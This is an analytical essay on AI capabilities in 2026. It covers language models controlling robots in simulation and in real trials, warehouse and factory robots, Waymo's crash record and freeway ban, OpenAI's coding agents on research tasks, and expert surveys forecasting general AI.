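Many of the failures came from poor orientation. When the researchers gave the models a cursor that showed the object at a chosen point in the image and its distance, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A compass reading helped every model that steered the robot dog. Colour overlays showing distance made little difference, and for most models, neither did extra time to reason.

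The same weakness appeared when models controlled a real robot dog. Opus 4.6 saw a small bin to the left of a crosshair on its camera image, concluded the way was clear, and walked the dog into the bin, which the dog dragged for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast, looking for a table, saw the table's reflection in a glass door and headed for the door. The researchers stopped the dog in time. No model managed to walk the dog once around the office corridors.

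The models did better when they supervised a trained policy called MolmoAct, accepting or changing its proposed movements. But on the 40 familiar tasks, every model lowered MolmoAct's success rate by overruling moves that would have worked. On three new tasks, which MolmoAct could never complete by itself, Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of attempts. A general model was therefore already useful in July for tasks the policy had not practised.

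### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without presenting it as a robot model, but people tried it on robots within days. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap arm and some brushes and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Williams, the fifth attempt was astonishingly good. Astra specified gripper positions itself, without a trained policy to carry out its instructions, and for a while it led the rankings on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot arms.

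The largest study of Astra's abilities, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), tested the model on twelve simulated benchmarks under generous conditions. It came out in October on the website of SenseNova, the AI brand of the Chinese company SenseTime. Where a benchmark came with demonstrations or notes from practice, Astra could study them beforehand and prepare advice, example movements and small programs, which it then had from the start of each test. Its network stayed the same. The researchers also let it take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The table gives success rates for five of the benchmarks.

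| Simulated tasks | Best trained system | Astra, usual step limit | Astra, up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered versions of the 40 LIBERO tasks | 50.0% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Humanoid walking and handling (SIMPLE) | 92.5% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| Robot hands with fingers (DexJoCo) | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| Two-handed precision work (Bench2Dex) | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| Long routes with several stops (LHPR-VLN) | 2.4% | 21.1% | 28.9% |

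On LIBERO, the best language model's success rate rose from 5.5% in July to 98.3% in October, but the newer model, Astra, also had better equipment. Besides its prepared notes, it had a tool that converted a point in the camera image into a position in the scene. A similar tool had made Mythos Preview five times as successful in July, but Astra's gain is too large for the tool alone to explain. Cai and colleagues also cite an evaluation on RoboDojo in which other leading language models succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials, so most models released by then lacked this ability.

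On four of the humanoid tasks, Astra succeeded in 85 of 120 attempts without the notes and 109 with them, a smaller difference than one might expect. The notes helped most when the test closely resembled the demonstrations. On a group of RoboDojo tasks that had no demonstrations of their own, Astra had to use notes from other tasks and did worse than on any other group.

The form of the commands could matter far more. On the household chores of the BEHAVIOR benchmark, Astra completed one chore in 100 when it had to specify the angle of every joint. It completed 37 when it could specify where each hand should go and leave the joint angles to standard software. A test of what a model can do with a body therefore partly measures the interface. The joint-angle result alone would have badly understated Astra's ability to plan and carry out housework.

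On RoboDojo, Astra's success rate rose from 27.6% to 81.9% with ten times the usual step limit, because it could detect a failed movement and try something else. But it did not always identify what had gone wrong. It once misidentified a mug as hanging on a peg because the handle and the peg overlapped in its camera image, and the mug ended up on the table. In another attempt, it hung up a pair of headphones, then pulled them off their stand while trying to straighten one earcup.

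Supervising a policy also worked better than in July. On RoboDojo, a trained policy alone succeeded in 6.9% of attempts and Astra alone in 15.6%. When Astra checked the policy's proposed moves four at a time, the two together succeeded in 25.8%. This is consistent with the July result because MolmoAct was good at the familiar LIBERO tasks and did worse when its moves were overruled, while the RoboDojo policy usually failed, so overruling it could do little harm.

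### The same model on real robots

Cai and colleagues then connected Astra to eight real robots. This time it had information about the robot and, in some cases, written advice from a person, but no demonstrations. Most trials had a limit of about an hour, and a person judged the result.

| Task | Robot | Successes | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put two blocks in a box, one on the other | One arm | 6 of 6 | 7–11 minutes |
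| Put pens in a holder | Two arms | 2 of 2 | 11–14 minutes |
| Fold a garment | One arm | 2 of 4 | 10–15 minutes |
| Find a washing machine and press a button | Wheeled robot | 2 of 2 | 41–52 minutes |
| Pick up a soft toy and drop it on the table | Humanoid | 2 of 3 | 75–88 minutes (successes) |
| Find a way to an object, door or person | Wheeled robot | 9 of 23 | Up to 8 minutes |
| Insert a plug into a socket | Three different single arms | 0 of 11 | 7–37 minutes |

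Astra reliably moved solid objects around a table, succeeding in 17 of 18 trials across the robots. The July models could not have done even that. The pen result is weaker evidence because it comes from demonstration runs chosen to show what Astra could do with two arms, and all the reported runs succeeded.

Astra failed to insert the plug with any of the three arms, failing eleven times in total. These failures do not prove that it could never do it, but they had clear causes. Astra picked up the plug without checking whether that grip would let it reach the socket. The gripper and the plug itself hid the pins from the camera. A first miss usually drove the plug into the socket's face, and some robots then shut down to prevent damage. In one attempt, Astra made 117 tool calls and used 10.6 million tokens. It detected that pushing no longer had much effect, backed off by two millimetres and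 reported that it could not confirm the plug was in.

Astra solved a similar problem when putting a flower in a vase. The gripper holding the flower by its stem blocked its own camera's view of the vase, and with only one arm, Astra dropped the flower beside the vase. With two arms, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, then put the flower in. People who steer robots rarely use a free arm this way, because they can see the scene directly.

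Fingers were harder to control than simple grippers. When Astra had to write its own program for grasping a toy with a robot hand, it failed in all three hour-long attempts. With a grasping program that a person had written, it succeeded three times out of three.

### What simulation leaves out

The two sets of results differ partly because the real tasks came without demonstrations. Some mistakes that are harmless in a simulator also cannot be undone on a real robot. Astra gained a great deal from extra steps in simulation, where a failed grasp does no damage and the motors never get hot. On real robots, touching the table while folding thin cloth could trigger an emergency stop, and a robot collecting flowers overheated in both of its runs.

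Most simulators also pause while the model computes its next action. In RoboDojo, the usual step limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, which Astra took an average of 55 minutes to compute. On the real humanoid, waiting for the model took up about 90% of each run.

Cai and colleagues tested Astra in a simulated flat where time keeps passing while the model decides what to do. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once a frying egg had set, but the burner went off about 90 seconds after the egg was ready, and by then the egg had charred. A faster model might have prevented this. Astra also opened the fridge to put away the milk and left it open for almost eight minutes while carrying fruit to the table. Speed would not have prevented that mistake, because Astra seemed to consider only the object in its hand.

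Simulation can still be good for comparing robots. NVIDIA reports that the ranking of policies on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, agrees closely with their ranking on a benchmark that uses real robots. The rankings could agree even if every policy did much worse in reality. They may also agree less closely when the comparison includes slow language models, which benefit most when the simulation's clock stops while they compute.

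### November 2026: knots, pianos and laundry

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Within days, a company named XDOF had tested it on Ember-0, in which a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks, 30 times each. XDOF completes all 480 attempts in a day by running six identical stations in parallel, and people label the failed grasps and collisions. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had an average success rate of 41.2% (about 198 of 480 attempts), compared with 19.6% (about 94) for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier.

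It was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to unfold a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. One success in 30 attempts would be enough to be first, so these results show that the tasks are possible, not that the robot can do them reliably. The improvement with tongs is more impressive. GPT-6 Astra picked up a slice of bread with them in 10% of attempts, and its successor did so in 90%. The newer model was also better at moving a potato crisp without crushing it, although the robot had no sense of touch.

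Artificial Analysis tested language models on real robot arms in October. Its November trial used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes, with changes to the room, the lighting and details such as the melody or the chess problem. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

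GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate varied greatly by task. It succeeded in every episode of playing a melody on a toy piano, doing addition on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. The other 21 came from 50 episodes of playing a chess move, carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher, pouring water through a coffee filter and watering plants. It never got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 dishwasher episodes, all the models together got five dishes into the rack.

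Only days earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra had unfolded a real T-shirt using XDOF's two-armed robot at a bench, so this result does not show that the models cannot handle cloth. The humanoid had to collect every item from a chair and get it through the door of a machine, and being able to unfold a shirt is only part of what that chore requires.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many such benchmarks into one rating. A 400-point lead gives a model ten-to-one odds of outscoring its rival on the same benchmark. Playground offers evaluations to companies that build robot models, so it benefits from interest in its rankings. The best rating rose more in the three months to November than in the whole previous year, and general language models took first and second place, ahead of every system designed for robots. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since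 January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months.

### What a success costs

On RoboDojo's hardest tasks with real robots, the best language model finishes about one in ten. Playground puts the price at 30 minutes and $115 for each completed task, which includes the failures. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is

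$$\frac{c}{p}$$

An attempt costs about $11.50 and takes three minutes. If the model succeeded nine times in ten, each completed task would cost about $13 at current computing prices. Playground predicts a success rate of roughly 90% within a year if progress continues at its pace since September, but only about 25% at the pace of the past two years. The faster forecast is little more than a guess, because it projects twelve months ahead from three months of data, and two models released eight days apart produced most of the recent jump.

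A higher success rate isn't always cheaper. Cai and colleagues reckon that a million tokens cost about a dollar, which gives these prices for RoboDojo in simulation:

| Set-up | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 15.6% | $2.60 | $16 |
| Astra checking a policy's moves, four at a time | 25.8% | $2.80 | $11 |
| Astra with prepared notes | 29.7% | $9.60 | $32 |
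| Astra with notes, checking a policy's moves | 54.2% | $19.30 | $36 |

The most successful arrangement costs more than three times as much per success as the cheapest. It may still be the better choice in a kitchen, where a failure can break a plate.

Reaction time is a bigger obstacle than money. On Ember-0, the average wait for the next set of movements fell from 15 seconds to 10.1 between the two versions of Astra. A legged robot that needs 83 decisions a second must receive one every 12 milliseconds, so the newer model is still more than 800 times too slow to keep it balanced. A faster program can handle balance instead. GPT-6 Astra walked a real humanoid up to a table in all three attempts by sending commands to turn, go and stop to the manufacturer's walking controller. This is enough for walking across a room, but the model still cannot react in time when someone bumps the table.

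Researchers disagree about whether that division of labour will last. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton said that Astra responds too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on the robot itself, so the robot would need a smaller model whenever its internet connection failed. Haoxiang You of Yale said, "Currently it's not very useful," but described roboticists as shocked by what it could do.

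### Which predictions have held up

Since September, general models have placed objects, used tongs and tied a knot by choosing the robot's movements themselves. These results count against the expectation that language models would plan and leave all the skilled movement to trained policies. That expectation was reasonable in July, when the best model completed 11 of 200 robot arm tasks.

The results fit the prediction that robots would walk before they could use their hands, but support it only weakly. Astra never moved the leg joints on the real humanoid, and when models had to work out leg movements in July, they failed at standing up. The results better support the explanation based on small errors and slow reactions, which predicts success where a faster program handles balance and the robot can try again. Astra did well under those conditions and badly when one bad push ended the attempt.

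Brooks's argument that dexterity requires touch now looks too strong for handling bread, crisps and T-shirts. He could be right about the plug, since people find the slots partly by feel. But Astra also had a poor view of the pins, and nobody has repeated the trial with a good camera angle and no touch, or with touch and a poor camera angle.

The models had some trouble with planning as well as movement. Astra usually chose sensible steps, but it lost track of the open fridge, and it let a sink overflow because it kept pushing the tap's handle instead of turning it. While making breakfast, it could see the bacon in the fridge but had parked the robot where the open door blocked its free arm. When it let go of the door to reach in, the door swung shut.

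### Have the models trained on robots?

These results are not evidence that general ability carries over to bodies unless the ability really is general. AI companies may have trained their models on robot data, in which case a good result shows only that a language model can be taught to control robots. Old test problems can cause the same difficulty. Berman and colleagues worried that models had read about the standard control exercises, so they invented a pinball game in which the player has to keep a ball in the air. All the models did poorly when they moved the flippers directly.

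Playground suggests that companies may have begun to tune their models for robots. Across 21 language models, those that were better at programming were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points higher than its programming scores predict, which multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by nine. Claude Fable 5.2's rating is 190 points higher than predicted, which triples its odds. General intelligence scores do not explain these differences either.

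This evidence is circumstantial, as Playground says its data cannot identify the cause. Better vision or spatial reasoning could have the same effect without any robot recordings. The suspicion also applies mainly to the November models. GPT-6 Astra was among the earlier models that set the pattern, and those models typically lie within 160 points of it. Its sudden success in September is therefore better evidence of transfer than its successor's larger success.

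How a system learned to use a robot arm may not matter for whether one system can do most things, but it matters a great deal for predicting what robots will do well next. If the skill comes from general ability, robots should improve even at chores that nobody has recorded. If it comes from robot data that the companies have been collecting, progress should be fastest on the chores they chose. The flower-in-the-vase task favours general ability, at least for GPT-6 Astra, because recordings of human operators hardly ever show a spare arm being moved to get a better view.

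## Working systems: warehouses, driverless cars and office tasks

Trials end when the researchers have their results, but a warehouse robot works for months. Over that time, its operator learns how often it fails, what each failure costs and what it does in situations nobody planned for. The operator also chooses the robot's work and often keeps the only full record of how it performed.

### From the laboratory to production

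In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots on fourteen tasks. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without a person controlling them. This excludes most industrial robots, such as an arm that follows a script to weld the same joint on thousands of car frames. For each task, they took the best robot of any shape and looked at how often it succeeded, how its speed compared with a person's, what it cost and whether it could cope with new objects and places. They then assigned the task to one of five stages.

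| Stage | What robots have done | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled conditions | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
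| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value | Picking warehouse items; inspecting things underwater |

Most adults could do thirteen of these tasks with a little instruction. The exception is underwater inspection at 50 metres or more, which robots already do commercially and which otherwise requires divers or a remotely operated vehicle. The other thirteen are spread across all five stages, so we can tell very little about robots' progress on a task from the fact that people find it easy.

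Robots already pick items in commercial warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, takes items from storage and stows them in compartments, and it has to handle a book differently from a bag of sweets. It makes each movement about as fast as a person does. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

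Package sorting is two stages lower. A humanoid made by Figure spent an hour turning packages so that a scanner could read their barcodes. The company released the uncut video and claimed 95% accuracy. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker, but this may matter less than it seems, because a robot working 20 hours a day at that speed does as much as a person does in five hours.

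The error rate matters more. Suppose a robot handles 300 items an hour for 20 hours, and a person needs two minutes to sort out each failure. At 99.9% reliability, six of the 6,000 items fail, and the person spends twelve minutes sorting them out. At 99%, the failures take two hours. At 95%, they take ten hours, so the robot has hardly replaced anyone.

Furniture assembly is at the bottom of the scale. The best robot Rivière and Denain found was at Berkeley, and it held planks in place while a person put in all the screws. It could work with only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

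The stages partly reflect how Rivière and Denain worded the tasks. Their furniture robot must assemble a piece it has never trained on, and their cooking robot must learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, but their picking robot doesn't have to work in a warehouse it has never seen. Picking might drop a stage or two if it did, and the furniture test would be easier if the robot only had to assemble one familiar shelf. The top two stages also depend on whether anyone has found the robot worth buying, which depends on wages and prices as well as ability.

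### What a fixed environment saves

A warehouse robot needs to cope with new objects, but not with new places or new tasks. Vulcan handles a very wide variety of goods, but its job, the storage units, the compartments and the lighting stay the same. It works in an area without people, and its hardware can barely move up, down or sideways. When it cannot handle an item, it calls for a person. Stretch is autonomous only while it unloads, so an employee has to bring it to the right container.

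Warehouse designers can also change the building to suit the robot. They can widen an aisle, fix a camera where nothing blocks its view or keep awkward items out of the robot's section. A family could make some of these changes at home, but they would not want to retrain the robot for each new object they bought, such as a saucepan.

How well a machine can plug in a connector depends a lot on the setting. The battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to insert connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed, even though the cables twist and sag. GPT-6 Astra failed all eleven times it tried to put a plug into a socket. The two systems differ in other ways too, but CATL's robots handle the same kind of battery pack repeatedly, so their builders can choose the grip and camera angle in advance. Connecting cables inside a cramped PC case is still at the second-lowest stage.

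Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main obstacle to wider use and advise against assuming it without a demonstration. The limited trials of laundry folding and tidying in unfamiliar homes are among the few demonstrations so far. Robots seem to benefit when their models first train on a broad range of data. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, the Toyota Research Institute found that such a model, once adapted to each task, matched or outperformed single-task models on nearly all tasks. But the robots already in commercial use are mostly purpose-built, because their tasks are simple enough that broad training adds little.

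Moving around is easier for robots than handling objects, and they have made more progress with it outside controlled buildings. Wheeled robots deliver meals in parts of Japan, and driverless trucks haul ore in remote mines. Both still depend on their surroundings staying roughly as expected, and delivery robots sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road.

### A humanoid on the Mercedes-Benz line

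Robots have improved since February, and one general-purpose robot model has been tested in working car factories. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable of its kind. The model ran on Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts, in the order the production line needed them, and put each in the right container, with a success rate of 96%. Another model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

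Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept pace with the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 attempts out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time.

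The trial does offer some evidence that the robot can transfer a task it has prepared for to a new place. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably and that its performance fell only slightly when it moved to the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). Cardenas sells the robot and gave no figure for the drop.

Laboratory results improved more unevenly. Google DeepMind tried the model on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the success rates. The success rate for closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%, for taking down a hanging mug from 29% to 75%, and for brushing rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. A robot that fails to sweep up rubbish about half the time is no use to a cleaning company, but six months earlier no robot running the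 older model could do even this well.

In Google DeepMind's own tests of the previous version, a humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but managed to screw one in only 36% of the time, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. People find the two tasks about equally easy. A likely reason is that a bulb already in its socket is lined up with the thread, while a robot putting one in has to find the thread first. Astra failed with the plug because of the same difficulty.

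### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the best-documented robots that deal with the public. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in November.

In a 2025 paper on Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, the company's researchers compared its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same kinds of vehicle, on the same kinds of road and in the same locations. A comparison with the national average would make Waymo look worse because it drives in cities, where crashes are frequent, and better because it avoids much of the worst weather. The study covered ordinary streets but not freeways. It included crashes whoever was to blame, so if another car hits a Waymo from behind at a red light, the crash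 counts against Waymo.

Matching of this kind leaves other differences. The human figures include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so the result does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. A driverless car going to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, so researchers must estimate how many are missing. None of these seems likely to explain the whole 82% difference, but they could explain some of it.

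The mileage is large enough to say a good deal about injuries and much less about deaths. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate 270 million miles would bring about 3.2. If deaths occur independently, the chance of having none at all is

$$e^{-3.2} \approx 0.04$$

Even zero deaths in all those miles would therefore be only just enough evidence, by the usual 5% standard, that a fleet was safer than the average driver. The comparison is even rougher because the national rate also covers rural roads and freeways.

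### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. By May 2026, its cars had repeatedly driven onto stretches closed for construction. In a post that SFist (2026) reprinted, passenger Elliot Slade described a car that "blasted through cones" at night and sped away from the police. Waymo stopped using freeways and recalled about 4,000 cars. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. After working on the problem, the company began returning to freeways on 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

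The repair worked for about three months. On 5 November three Waymos entered a section of Route 101 that was closed for construction, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because cars kept entering work zones despite earlier corrections.

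Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had been offering them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The ban does not contradict the crash figures. The injury count would not include the incident at the Route 101 closure, because Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing collided. The department was judging the risk to road workers. Three harmless entries are weak evidence of safety. If each had a 50% chance of injuring someone, all three would still end harmlessly one time in eight.

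An average can also hide a bad record on a small part of the driving. Suppose that 5% of Waymo's miles were on freeways and that its cars were no safer there than people, while on other streets they had 86% fewer injury crashes. If people crash equally often on both kinds of road, the overall rate as a share of the human rate would be

$$0.95 \times 0.14 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.18$$

That is still 82% fewer. These numbers are invented, and nothing published shows that Waymo crashes more on freeways. But if the 2026 analysis leaves out freeways, as the 2025 paper did, it provides no evidence about Waymo's crash rate on them.

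Freeways are normally simple to drive on. Traffic goes one way, there are no pedestrians, and the lanes look much the same for miles. Construction changes that overnight. The painted lines may still lead straight ahead while cones direct traffic elsewhere, and each site has its own arrangement of signs, lorries and people. Waymo has not published a detailed explanation of the failures, but they fit the pattern from warehouses, where robots do well as long as their surroundings stay as expected.

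Most human drivers would see at once that the road was closed. They find it harder to stay alert on the hundredth identical trip, which is easy for a computer. Much of Waymo's advantage in the crash figures probably comes from avoiding drunk and distracted driving, which takes no special skill at the wheel. The cars are worse than people at recognising something like a closed road, which hardly anyone thinks of as a skill. This fits Moravec's observation that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines.

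Waymo's cars also share software, so several can make the same mistake. When a human driver misreads a road closure, the next driver usually doesn't repeat the mistake, although some people do follow the car in front. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure. Sharing software also means that every car gets a repair that works, but the events of November show that a company can wrongly think it has repaired a fault. KataGo's developers had the same experience with ring-shaped groups of stones.

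To resume freeway service, Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complicated conditions. It plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

### Research work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the most detailed figures on office work. The November report covers how much coding agents (language models that write and run programs by themselves) speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

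| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human help. The time bands are also estimates, because nobody timed people doing the same work. By October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

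Success depended more on the type of work than on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

In this office, the tasks that are hard for the machine seem to be hard for people too. Agents fail more often at longer tasks, which people presumably also find harder. Code that serves a model has to run fast on many chips at once, and some of its faults appear only under heavy traffic, so companies pay specialists to write it. Watching a training run mostly means checking charts and noticing when something goes wrong, which is tedious for a person but takes less skill. This is only loosely the reverse of Moravec's pattern, because OpenAI did not have people rate the difficulty of each kind of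 work.

Here, as with robots, how hard a task is for people is not a reliable general guide to how hard it is for machines. Writing serving code is far easier for a trained engineer than refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI did in the same month. Serving code may be harder for machines because, unlike a formal proof, it can pass every test and still fail in use.

A success rate of 46% would be hopeless in a warehouse or a car, but it can be useful in an office because a person can check the work before anyone relies on it. Suppose a task would take a person $h$ hours, checking the agent's attempt takes $c$ hours, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. If the person starts again after every failure, the average human time is

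$$c + (1 - p)h$$

For a three-hour task with half an hour of checking, this comes to about 2.1 hours at a 46% success rate, a saving of 29%. The saving is 62% at a 79% success rate and 8% at a 25% success rate. The agent saves time whenever $p$ is greater than $c/h$, here 17%. The calculation assumes that the checker finds every mistake. It also leaves out the cost of the agents. Some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on them, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

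OpenAI's researchers decide what to give the agents, so the success rates cover only the tasks they chose. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, progress can look slower than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and four-fifths of its tasks are easy. Its overall rate is 70%. If it improves to 90% and 40%, but half its tasks are now hard, the overall rate falls to 65%. Progress can also look faster than it is if people learn to avoid giving the agent tasks it does badly.

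Another problem is that OpenAI's earlier report, from September, left uncertain results out of its success charts, as The Rundown AI noted. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 47 fail and nobody can classify the other 13, leaving those 13 out gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%. In that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had also needed a person to step in, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the system worked unaided.

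### Rare events, hidden help and outside checks

Long use reveals problems that a trial is too short to find. If a situation comes up once in 100,000 attempts, a trial of 500 attempts has about a 0.5% chance of including it. A fleet that makes 10,000 attempts a day encounters it about every ten days. Waymo had tested on California's freeways for years before it opened them to the public, but it was still unprepared for the closures.

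Commercial use also shows whether a robot is worth its cost. Dyna Robotics, another company in Rivière and Denain's survey, folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the required standard. A laundry has little reason to keep paying for a robot that ruins its towels, so a continuing contract is evidence that a demonstration video can't provide. But the company chose towels and napkins, which are flat and nearly identical, so its success doesn't show that robots can fold all laundry commercially. In separate tests, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans.

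People often help deployed robots in ways that a success rate may not show. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but the company acknowledges that people had to take over remotely in many unusual situations. Rivière and Denain sometimes infer from a long deployment that a system is reliable. That inference is reasonable for a robot submarine 300 metres down, with nobody on hand to help, but weaker for a robot in an office corridor, where a remote operator can step in several times a day.

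The number of robots in use can also be misleading. Amazon has installed more than a million, but most have little autonomy, so the total is better evidence of how well Amazon has organised its warehouses than of what robots can work out for themselves.

Nearly all the figures come from companies that profit when the results look good. Waymo's cars run on public roads, where passengers post videos and police see the cars, and a state agency can suspend the company's permit. Its failures therefore became known even though its own crash analysis did not include them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the 79% against the agents' work, and Mercedes-Benz has not published a count of dropped brackets.

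## Surveys and forecasts of general AI and superintelligence

Forecasts of general AI and superintelligence come from surveys of experts, forecasting websites and models that extend past trends. In all three, the predicted date depends heavily on how the question describes the machine.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

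Another question was when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The 774 researchers who answered gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2116. The instructions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

The two answers are 69 years apart, but the questions are nearly equivalent. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as examining patients, operating and talking to families. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job. Full automation should therefore come no later than when machines can do every task.

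The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. Before the researchers gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. A job may also seem to be more than its tasks. A nurse, for example, has to notice which task needs doing next, which is arguably a task too, but one that is easy to leave out when listing what nurses do.

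Some researchers may have answered the occupations question as if it asked about adoption, despite the instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the question as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, which the survey's wording rules out. Language models drafted most of the review and the people who checked it missed the error, so busy researchers filling in the survey could have misread the question too.

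The way the survey combines answers also widens the gap. The headline date is the year in which the average of everyone's probabilities reaches 50%, and this average tends to rise slowly in the distant future. If it rises by half a percentage point a year, lowering everyone's probabilities by ten points delays the date by twenty years. A sceptical minority also has a large effect. If two in five researchers see almost no chance this century, the other three must average 83% before the overall figure reaches 50%.

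The gap also appears outside the 2023 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey with 352 respondents, and there was another large survey in 2022.

| Survey | Even chance of every task | Even chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines being able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Different wordings of the same definition can shift the forecast by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

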